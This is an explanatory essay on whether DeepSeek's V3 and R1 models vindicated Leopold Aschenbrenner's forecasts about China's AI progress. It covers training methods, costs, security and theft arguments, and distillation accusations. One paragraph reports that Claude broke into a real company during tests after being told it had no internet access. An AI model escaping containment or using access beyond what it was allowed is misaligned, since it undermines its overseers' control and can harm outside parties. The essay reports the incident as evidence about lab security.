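# DeepSeek and Leopold Aschenbrenner's Warnings about China's AI Capability

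## What Aschenbrenner said about China in 2024, and what DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It released a model named V3 in late December 2024 and another, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best model that the American company OpenAI then sold. Seven months before R1's release, a former OpenAI researcher named Leopold Aschenbrenner had warned that China could catch up with the United States in AI. People have since argued about whether DeepSeek proved him right.

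Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19, and joined OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on how to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. In Goldman's (2025) profile of him for *Fortune*, Aschenbrenner says that he had shared a harmless planning document with three outside researchers, and that the company really objected to a memo in which he called its defences against foreign theft grossly inadequate. OpenAI denies this.

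In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, and launched a hedge fund of the same name to invest based on its thesis. (The fund grew very large and then lost most of its value in July 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*.) His main forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the cognitive work of skilled people across most fields, including AI research, might well arrive around 2027. Copies of it would then take over AI research and speed it up enormously, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. This would produce superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, and he expected the first country to build it to hold a decisive military advantage.

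### The path he saw for China

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American laboratories, and that many were near-copies of models American companies had given away. But he thought that if the Chinese Communist Party decided AGI mattered, it had a clear route, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." His argument for this, made in one chapter on China and one on security, contains five claims that can be checked against events.

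Aschenbrenner began with chips. Engineers label generations of chip manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. China had shown it could make 7nm chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which it cannot buy, and he wrote that "7nm is enough!" Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, had built its A100 on a 7nm process, and he credited most of the gains in AI chips to better design rather than finer manufacturing. He guessed that Huawei's 7nm chip gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia equivalent, and thought China could make up the difference by spending more. He conceded that nobody outside China knew how many of these chips it could produce.

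Aschenbrenner thought electricity would be the limit on the largest training clusters. He expected companies to build a trillion-dollar cluster that would draw 100 gigawatts. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American capacity had stayed about flat and new projects waited for permits. So China might simply build more. This claim depends on the previous one, because electricity can be the limit only for a country that already has enough chips.

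Better training methods reduce the compute, or computing power, needed to reach a given level of performance. In his security chapter, Aschenbrenner estimated that they reduce it by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. These gains multiply, so a laboratory two years behind on methods needs a cluster ten times larger to keep up, and one four years behind needs a cluster a hundred times larger. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret, and he thought those secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He thought that US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, raised Chinese compute costs perhaps threefold, so on his numbers a single year's worth of leaked methods would cancel their effect.

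The secrets he had in mind included ways past the "data wall", his term for the limit laboratories faced as they ran out of text to train on. He expected the solutions to be reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and data that models generate themselves. He thought China would be stuck without those methods, and predicted that a few American laboratories would pull far ahead of everyone else, including the makers of freely downloadable models, unless the secrets leaked.

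In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key AI breakthroughs to China in 12 to 24 months, or between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In some places he stated this without qualification, and in others he added "without better security". The routes he described were mundane: thousands of employees with access and almost no background checks, loose talk at San Francisco parties, and a Chinese company offering someone $100 million to change jobs. Some people had objected that stolen recipes are useless without hands-on experience. He replied that Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training jobs, and that the recipe could be explained in a one-hour call.

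He put the theft of a finished model last on his timetable. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. He thought stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would help China little. He feared the theft of the first model able to automate AI research, because the thief could use it to start an intelligence explosion at once, however far behind they had been. He still wanted work on protecting weights to start immediately, since he expected it to take years.

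These forecasts were conditional. Aschenbrenner expected China to make its great effort "if and when" the party "wakes up to AGI", and he allowed that Beijing might be incompetent or overregulate the industry, though he would not count on it. He also assumed that security at American labs would stay as bad as it was. If it improved, he expected a "reasonably comfortable" American lead. Although he wrote "7nm is enough!", he called export controls "incredibly prescient". He complained that Washington protected the chips but not the algorithms.

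### Why months mattered to him

Aschenbrenner worried about China partly because a close race would make accidents more likely. He expected the intelligence explosion to be dangerous for whoever ran it, because nobody yet knew how to make AI much smarter than people do what its makers intended. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle to check its systems, or move a large share of its compute from making AI stronger to making it safe, but a country two months ahead would lose its lead if it did either. It and its rival would therefore both race and skip precautions.

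He had little hope that a treaty could fix this. He thought any government that took AGI seriously enough to sign one would also believe it might never catch up if it fell a few months behind, which would give it a strong reason to cheat. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Goldman reports that several people in AI safety thought this way of talking would itself intensify the race.

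A Chinese laboratory could therefore do the damage Aschenbrenner feared even if it was a few months behind.

### V3: a large model on a small budget

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone may download the weights. DeepSeek also published long technical reports on how it made the models.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, but it uses only about 37 billion of them, or one eighteenth, for each token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces the arithmetic proportionately. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and in an ordinary model every parameter in every layer takes part. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called "experts", and a trained router that activates only eight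 of them for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). The router scores how well each expert fits the token, selects the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. A shared expert also processes every token.

The known weakness of this design is that the router can keep choosing the same few experts. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, which makes the model somewhat worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler fix. The company's engineers add a small positive or negative amount to each expert's score, and after every training step they lower it for overused experts and raise it for underused ones. This adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much each one contributes.

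DeepSeek also saved compute by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and by having chips calculate while data was still travelling between them. Calculating during transfers suited its cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, because the H800 was a version of Nvidia's best chip at the time with slower connections between chips. Nvidia had designed it for China to comply with the export controls.

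The report also gives a training cost of $5.576 million, a figure that was later quoted around the world. It assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, and a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000.

The arithmetic is sound. The main run would take about 54 days on 2,048 chips, which agrees with the "less than two months" in the report. But the cost figure covers only one successful run. The engineers say it excludes their earlier research and their test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it is based on an assumed rental price for chips in DeepSeek's own cluster, not on what the cluster cost to buy. It is therefore not comparable to the entire budget of an American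 laboratory, though many people made that comparison the following month.

### R1: learning to reason by trial and reward

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Such a model works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described a method that produced similar results.

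Their experiment started from the basic version of V3, before any tuning, and the resulting model is called R1-Zero. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Training repeated a short loop:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, and have it write 16 separate attempts.
2. Score every attempt by fixed rules. A correct final answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.
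3. Compare each attempt with the other 15. Its "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely, with limits on how far one step can move the model.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to be hard enough that the starting model sometimes fails, and the model has to be good enough to sometimes succeed. The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate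 how well an attempt is going. Using the group's average instead makes that second model unnecessary.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. (The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the final figure as 77.9%.) When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's written reasoning also grew longer as training went on, and it began to recheck its own steps without having been shown how.

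R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the team first tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand readable examples and ran the reinforcement learning again. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added about 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks. They then retrained the base model on all of this data and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The revised paper puts the combined cost of R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, which excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

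These are DeepSeek's published scores, next to those of OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1:

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | V3 | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 759 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
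| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs (%) | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA, factual recall (%) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, but scored slightly lower in science and much lower on factual questions. R1's lead on the AIME, a mathematics contest, was less than one question out of thirty.

DeepSeek tested its own models and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The AIME questions could have been in the training text; DeepSeek filtered for them but acknowledges that its filter would miss a paraphrase. But R1 also scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad that postdates the base model's training data, where GPT-4o scored 10.8%. ARC Prize, an outside group that runs a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, found that R1-Zero, R1 and o1 on its low-compute setting all scored around 15–20%, against 5% for GPT-4o. So R1 does seem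 to match o1 on reasoning.

It also covered research that Aschenbrenner had wanted to keep secret. He had named reinforcement learning as one of the secrets that would decide the race, and seven months later DeepSeek made a working method for it freely available.

### The last week of January 2025

DeepSeek offered R1 free through a chatbot app, which within a week became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, wiping out close to $600 billion of the company's value. Investors had seen a model about as good as OpenAI's and a training bill of under $6 million, and many concluded that the industry would need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

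Graham Duncan, an investor in Aschenbrenner's fund and adviser to it, told Goldman that the fund bought during the sell-off because Aschenbrenner and his director of research, who had been following DeepSeek for some time, thought the market was overreacting.

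## Three readings of DeepSeek: warnings confirmed, misdirected or little affected

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have said publicly whether DeepSeek bore out his warnings. The closest he seems to have come to commenting on it was buying during the sell-off. In November 2026 he sent his investors a 167-page letter whose main forecasts were that AI might advance more in 2027 than in the previous three years combined and that superintelligence might arrive in 2028, according to 晓静 (2026), *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*.

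People disagree about what DeepSeek proved. Some think it confirmed that China was a serious competitor. Others think Aschenbrenner was right that the technology would spread to China but wrong about how. A third group thinks DeepSeek should hardly change anyone's forecast, though not all for the same reason.

### The case that he was right

According to *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the conventional wisdom before R1 was that the United States had a decisive advantage in the best language models, partly because its companies could afford so much compute. Some people who worried about AI risk had been more dismissive of China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, collects their failed predictions. One member wrote that China had "neither the resources nor any interest"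 in competing to build AGI. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries".

Aschenbrenner compares well with these people. He had a low opinion of Chinese models in June 2024, but he refused to assume that they would stay behind.

Leahy replied to the post that only American companies were stoking a race to AGI when he spoke, and that others had joined since. He compared his critic to someone in 2008 mocking a person for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. Another commenter thought the predictions had mostly held up because China still lacked compute, its rulers still cared more about stability than about being first, and everyone had expected it to follow quickly behind. The point about compute is fair, but people who thought China had no interest in competing did not expect it to follow quickly.

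American politicians and investors immediately took DeepSeek as a warning. President Trump and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, both called R1 a "wake-up call", as R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 1* recounts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957 (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). None of them mentioned Aschenbrenner in these remarks, and it is hard to find anyone prominent who credited him by name in those weeks. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to become much more involved, but the alarm did not lead people to his remedies. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, thought R1 made Trump's repeal of his predecessor's executive order on AI more important, because he said the order had "hamstrung" American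 companies.

In March 2026, Harris posted *How did Leopold do?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to check the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay (Harris, 2026). The review found that competition between the United States and China had intensified as Aschenbrenner predicted, and that he had been right about most of the details, including 7nm chips, electricity and espionage. It also found that he had failed to foresee China's independent innovation and how well freely downloadable models would do.

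A commenter, JoshYou, wrote below the review that Chinese companies looked "a lot more competitive" than when the essay came out, even allowing for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He thought this "counts somewhat towards [Aschenbrenner's] thesis". By November 2026 Stephen Witt was less guarded in the *New Yorker*. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Witt listing several of the essay's forecasts, including that Chinese spies would target AI companies, and concluding that "all this has occurred". But Aschenbrenner also predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak, and a company can be targeted without losing anything.

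The best reply is that Aschenbrenner not only called China a serious competitor but also described how it would catch up, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, far too few to count as outbuilding the United States, and a lab can publish a good model without stealing anything. JoshYou himself saw "little or no evidence of a scaling-pilled AI push from China", meaning a national effort based on the belief that ever more compute will produce AGI.

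Another commenter, huw, went further and saw no arms race. He argued that China had only laboratories that distil other companies' models, was years from making a capable chip, and had launched no state cyberattack to steal weights or algorithms. Harris posted an answer from Claude that the remark about distillation was too strong because DeepSeek had made real advances in model design. Linch, a third commenter, doubted that evidence of espionage would have come out by then.

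DeepSeek is good evidence that a Chinese company could get close to the best American ones. It is much weaker evidence for the route Aschenbrenner described, and it counts against his forecast that freely downloadable models would fall far behind.

### Right about the spread, wrong about the route

The blogger Philipp Dubach makes the most developed version of this criticism in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), published in May and updated in August. He finds most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure sound, but thinks the security argument went wrong because it was modeled on the Manhattan Project.

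Dubach thinks secrecy worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and governments could control both. Nothing comparable limits AI. Anyone can copy a model's weights once they are out, and methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering. By his account, DeepSeek used public knowledge and reverse-engineered training recipes to match o1's reasoning on a budget that American laboratories would have thought impossibly small. Tighter security at those laboratories might keep spies out, but it would not stop a capable rival from redoing the work. Dubach concludes that the security argument "correctly predicted diffusion but identified the wrong channel."

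He thinks this damages more than one forecast, because the essay's case for a government-run AGI project requires that compute keep growing, that China be dangerous in the way described, and that the problem of controlling AI be solvable. If any one of these is false, the conclusion fails.

The dates support Dubach, since R1 appeared months before the period when Aschenbrenner expected the key breakthroughs to leak. However, Dubach misdescribes the forecast when he writes that China did not catch up "by stealing weights as he predicted", because Aschenbrenner expected China to steal algorithms first. Dubach's criticism still applies to the actual forecast if DeepSeek worked out its methods from public sources.

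Others reached similar conclusions. In January 2025, The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) argued that DeepSeek had caught up in months, and that no lab, open or closed, could therefore keep a lasting technological advantage. In June 2026, Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard written partly with AI, marked only one of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as clearly wrong: that open models would fade while secret algorithms gave America a durable lead. Edison put DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best closed models, at a fraction of the price. He said he would reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row, or if there were both proof that open models owed much of their performance to distillation and a lasting way to block it.

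NickLaing, who had praised Aschenbrenner's record under Harris's review, disagreed. He thought open models were still far behind, and that investors would not be investing so heavily in the leading companies if they had no lasting advantage. Edison conceded that open models can do well without the leaders losing their lead. But he argued that if a nearly equal model can be downloaded a few months later, secrecy only delays a rival.

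Security that delays a rival by only a few months might still matter a lot. If a rival could not steal the first model able to automate AI research, it would need months to rebuild it, while the leader's copies were already improving on it. DeepSeek does not show that security would be useless in that case. It does make it harder to believe that security alone could give the United States the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted. If rivals can usually catch up within six months, the close race he feared becomes more likely.

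Some critics object to the goal of an American lead in AI. They call Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "AGI realists". Amodei had responded to DeepSeek by calling for export controls to keep the best AI in American and allied hands. The critics think both men give too little weight to how other countries react to a dominant power. A country that fears permanent subordination may arm faster or take greater risks, and a lead in AI might not last long enough to justify provoking that. They also think people worried about R1 because a Chinese company had made it, when they should have asked whether anyone ought to release very capable models with no restrictions. The objection applies however DeepSeek caught up, but it requires a safer alternative to an American lead, and Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would not hold.

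### Greenblatt's argument that little changed

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded to people who had concluded from DeepSeek that the gap between the United States and China would be smaller when AI became transformative. His *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* does not name Aschenbrenner, but it starts from nearly the same premise. It argues that if very powerful AI arrives soon, American companies will not have had time to secure it and China will probably steal it, in which case the quality of China's own models matters much less.

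He divides the future into stages and uses the think tank RAND's five-level security scale. At level 3 a company can probably keep out criminal gangs, and at level 4 it can resist most routine operations by the most capable states.

- When AI can speed up the labour of AI research tenfold, he expects security at level 3 or below. China could easily steal the model if it wanted to, and might well want to.
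- When AI outperforms the top human experts, he expects security at level 4 or below, and more determined thieves. He thinks the model probably gets stolen.
- When AI is far beyond human ability, he expects security to be good enough to prevent theft, partly because AI will have helped to build it.

Both countries would then have models able to replace human experts. The gap between them would depend on how much compute each had, how quickly each adapted to a stolen model and how well each used it. Greenblatt thinks compute matters most, because the AI can help with the other two. He therefore considers export controls especially important, and wants them to cover chips for running models as well as for training them. He expects the United States would likewise steal from DeepSeek if DeepSeek were ahead and kept its models secret.

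How much DeepSeek matters depends heavily on how likely China is to steal the model. As an invented example, suppose that before DeepSeek you expected China to be 18 months behind at the critical moment without theft, and that you now expect 6. If China steals the model, the gap is equally small with or without DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore shortens the expected gap by 12 months multiplied by the chance that China does not steal the model. That is 1.2 months if theft is 90% likely and 8.4 months if it is 30% likely.

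Some evidence suggests that security is as weak as Greenblatt assumes. The review Harris posted found it still roughly as inadequate in March 2026 as Aschenbrenner had described. According to Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 tests that summer and found three occasions on which Claude had broken into a real company. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, which was untrue. A company that is wrong about what its own test machines can reach probably has other weaknesses. However, these incidents were failures to contain a model, which is a different task from keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

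Nobody has shown that China stole a leading model's weights, but that also matters little, because Greenblatt's forecast is about more powerful models than those of 2025. According to 晓静's report on Aschenbrenner's letter, the evaluation group METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. So models may only now be approaching the stage at which Greenblatt expects theft to begin to matter. His premise is plausible, but giving it a 90% probability would be confident.

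Greenblatt accepts that DeepSeek changes a few things even on his own assumptions. A stronger Chinese industry, he says, would put a stolen model to use faster, and it makes security look somewhat less worthwhile and harder to win political support for. One reader questioned whether compute would decide the outcome if the rivalry turned violent, and asked who would win if one side had ten times the compute and the other had far more drones.

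Others thought DeepSeek changed little because China was still well behind. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, an early 2025 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts pointed out that DeepSeek had bought its chips before export controls covered them. He also said that Western companies already knew many of its techniques and could copy the rest and run them with more compute. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called the whole episode "more of a hiccup". Roberts and Greenblatt agree that DeepSeek was not a turning point, but Roberts expected the American lead to last, while Greenblatt expected most of it to disappear through theft.

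### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Greenblatt's and Aschenbrenner's arguments both depend on what the Chinese government is trying to do. Greenblatt's argument about theft applies only if the thieves want the model, and Aschenbrenner forecast a great Chinese effort only once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI".

Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, the political commentator Richard Hanania doubted that China would recognize AI's importance in time. He thought governments mostly copy what their peers consider normal rather than seek whatever would make them most powerful. He noted that many Americans had expected China to embrace engineering human embryos, but it imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years for editing the genes of babies. Hanania worried that Aschenbrenner would persuade Washington to treat AI as a weapon, and that Beijing would then copy Washington. The podcaster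 Dwarkesh Patel had raised this risk with Aschenbrenner, who called it a tough trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him.

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely had looked for evidence that China was racing to build AGI, after a member of a US congressional commission told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't racing, but he asked why the commission, if it had evidence, had left it out.

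The LessWrong post listed Lovely among the people DeepSeek had proved wrong, along with Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had often pointed out how little AI research came from China. Lovely replied in the comments that V3 and R1 were impressive but had not pushed the limits of what AI could do. It was therefore unclear that they refuted Gwern, although he thought part of what Gwern had said now looked weaker. He still saw no evidence that "China" was racing. By that standard the United States was not racing either, because some of its companies were racing but its government was not running the effort. He conceded, however, that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI and "changed the landscape a lot".

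The post's author asked Lovely what would change his mind. Lovely said it would take something dramatic, such as the state gathering a large share of the country's compute into projects it owned or had contracted. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which China puts almost half of its AI compute under one national effort beside a nuclear power station. The author replied that this was a quarrel over words, because China had caught up whether or not anyone called it a race. That reply is reasonable for judging DeepSeek's models, but not for judging Aschenbrenner's forecast. Aschenbrenner expected the state to supply the enormous building programme, and a company catching up through efficiency is little evidence either way about whether that programme is coming.

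Beijing's actions since then look more like industrial policy than a crash programme. Roberts described DeepSeek's focus on AGI as an exception in China, where most companies were competing to cut costs and sell practical products, although national and local governments had set aside tens of billions of dollars for chipmaking. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set AI adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says that limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities have both led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. China plans to be a world leader in AI by 2030, a goal American officials hear about constantly, but Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) describes brutal competition among Chinese companies rather than one national team.

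According to JoshYou, the Chinese government had been discouraging and delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips in order to help Huawei, even though China's AI companies wanted the chips. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, would probably have allowed the imports.

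## Did DeepSeek catch up by theft, by copying outputs or by its own research?

Aschenbrenner's most testable claim about China in Situational Awareness was that the country would be "stuck at the data wall" without breakthroughs such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 about seven months after Situational Awareness was published.

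So China was not stuck. Whether that counts against Aschenbrenner depends on how DeepSeek did it, because he had also predicted that the breakthroughs would leak. If DeepSeek got the method from inside an American laboratory, he was right and the leak came early, but if it worked the method out from public research, he overestimated what secrecy could achieve. DeepSeek might also have trained its models on the outputs of American models, which is harder to count for or against him. More than one of these could have happened.

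### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

DeepSeek has published a lot of its own research. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei credited V3 with "genuine and impressive innovations", and as the head of a rival company he had little reason to flatter it. He singled out its mixture-of-experts design and its use of memory. A language model uses the earlier text each time it produces a token. To avoid repeating the same arithmetic, it stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token, and in a long document these fill much of a chip's memory. V3 instead stores one much shorter list per token and computes the keys and values from it, a technique called multi-head latent attention.

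R1's reinforcement learning also draws on work that DeepSeek had already published. The step that scores each attempt against its group's average comes from a paper that *DeepSeek-R1* cites, which Zhihong Shao and other DeepSeek researchers released in February 2024. That was four months before Aschenbrenner's essay and seven months before OpenAI introduced o1.

In February 2024, DeepSeek still lacked proof that reinforcement learning on this scale would produce a model like o1. OpenAI supplied that proof by releasing o1 and saying that it had used reinforcement learning to train it. Knowing that an approach works helps a competitor a great deal, because the competitor can stop using compute on the alternatives, and no security programme can hide that the approach works once the product is on sale.

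Amodei thought R1 "essentially replicates" o1 and was much less interesting than V3. He thought it appeared so quickly because in early 2025 every company was still spending very little on training models to reason, and going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Anyone with a strong base model could therefore make a good reasoning model. He expected this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If he was right, R1 shows that a new method is easy to reproduce in its first months, but is weaker evidence about methods that take enormous experiments to get right.

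V3's low cost made some people suspect foul play, but it was less strange than it looked. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. The expected saving is the yearly factor raised to the power of the gap in years:

- At Amodei's rate, 4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2 and 4^(10/12) ≈ 3.2, so V3 should have cost 2.2 to 3.2 times less.
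- At Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year, 10^(0.5 × 7/12) ≈ 2.0 and 10^(0.5 × 10/12) ≈ 2.6, so it should have cost 2.0 to 2.6 times less.

The actual saving was probably larger. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it was 3.6 to 9 times DeepSeek's stated $5.6 million. But Amodei argued that V3 was also a worse model than Sonnet, by a factor of about two in compute, which he thought was generous to V3. Doubling the saving expected from his rate of cost decline gives a factor of 4.5 to 6.3, and he accepted a factor as high as 8. V3's cost was therefore near the trend, but only if a competitor's guess about how much worse the model was is roughly right.

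The research group Epoch AI also thought V3's efficiency was not highly unusual, based on a trend of efficiency improving about threefold a year. But in Epoch's own comparison, V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute. At threefold a year, that saving should take about two years, and Llama had come out only five months before V3. However, Llama was an easy model to beat on efficiency because it put every token through all of its parameters.

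V3 cost roughly what the industry's rate of improvement predicts, so good engineering is enough to explain it. If it had cost fifty times less than that, the explanation would have to be something unusual, possibly stolen methods. But a cost on trend doesn't rule out theft, because a company that had copied everything from OpenAI would also be on trend. The better evidence against wholesale copying is that DeepSeek published specific methods, some of them before the American models it supposedly copied came out.

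### Whether it trained on American models' answers

Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. David Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Taipei Times, 2026). At the time, neither he nor OpenAI released evidence that outsiders could check.

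Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025 that he had not looked closely at OpenAI's evidence. He thought distillation could leave traces, because a distilled model picks up the mannerisms of the model it learned from, and he hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test. Resemblance alone is poor evidence, because two companies that train similar models on similar text will get similar mistakes, and by 2024 the web contained a lot of text from ChatGPT.

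DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They conceded that the base model had been trained on whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. The denial is fairly narrow because it covers only OpenAI's reasoning examples, and DeepSeek did not release the training data needed to verify it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, still found it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the training method worked without outputs from OpenAI's models.

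*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) contains the best evidence on R1 and reports scores for each stage of training. R1-Zero, which was given no worked solutions after its base training, scored 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. When the team started by tuning the base model on a few thousand readable examples, the score after the first stage was only 59.0%. More reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. If those examples had secretly contained o1's reasoning, they should have raised the score. By DeepSeek's account, they came from R1-Zero's own attempts, which people and V3 then rewrote to be easier to read.

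OpenAI had also made o1 hard to distill by hiding its full reasoning from users. Distillation is therefore an unlikely explanation for R1's reasoning. It could have contributed more to V3, whose training text nobody outside DeepSeek has been able to inspect.

Later evidence of distillation is stronger. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified specific DeepSeek researchers from request records.

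Anthropic said DeepSeek wanted three things from Claude. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the step-by-step reasoning that could have led to it, which produces training examples for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The rest asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects.

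This was real copying, but DeepSeek's share of it was small. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to retrain R1, so even if it had trained a similar model on every exchange, they would have made up less than a fifth of a dataset that size. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so we can't infer much about R1 from it.

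Anthropic concluded that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. That is more believable for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, because MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A writer at Just Security claimed more cautiously that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably true, but it leaves open how much of the gain came from distillation, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate for any DeepSeek model. Both companies also compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls it already supported.

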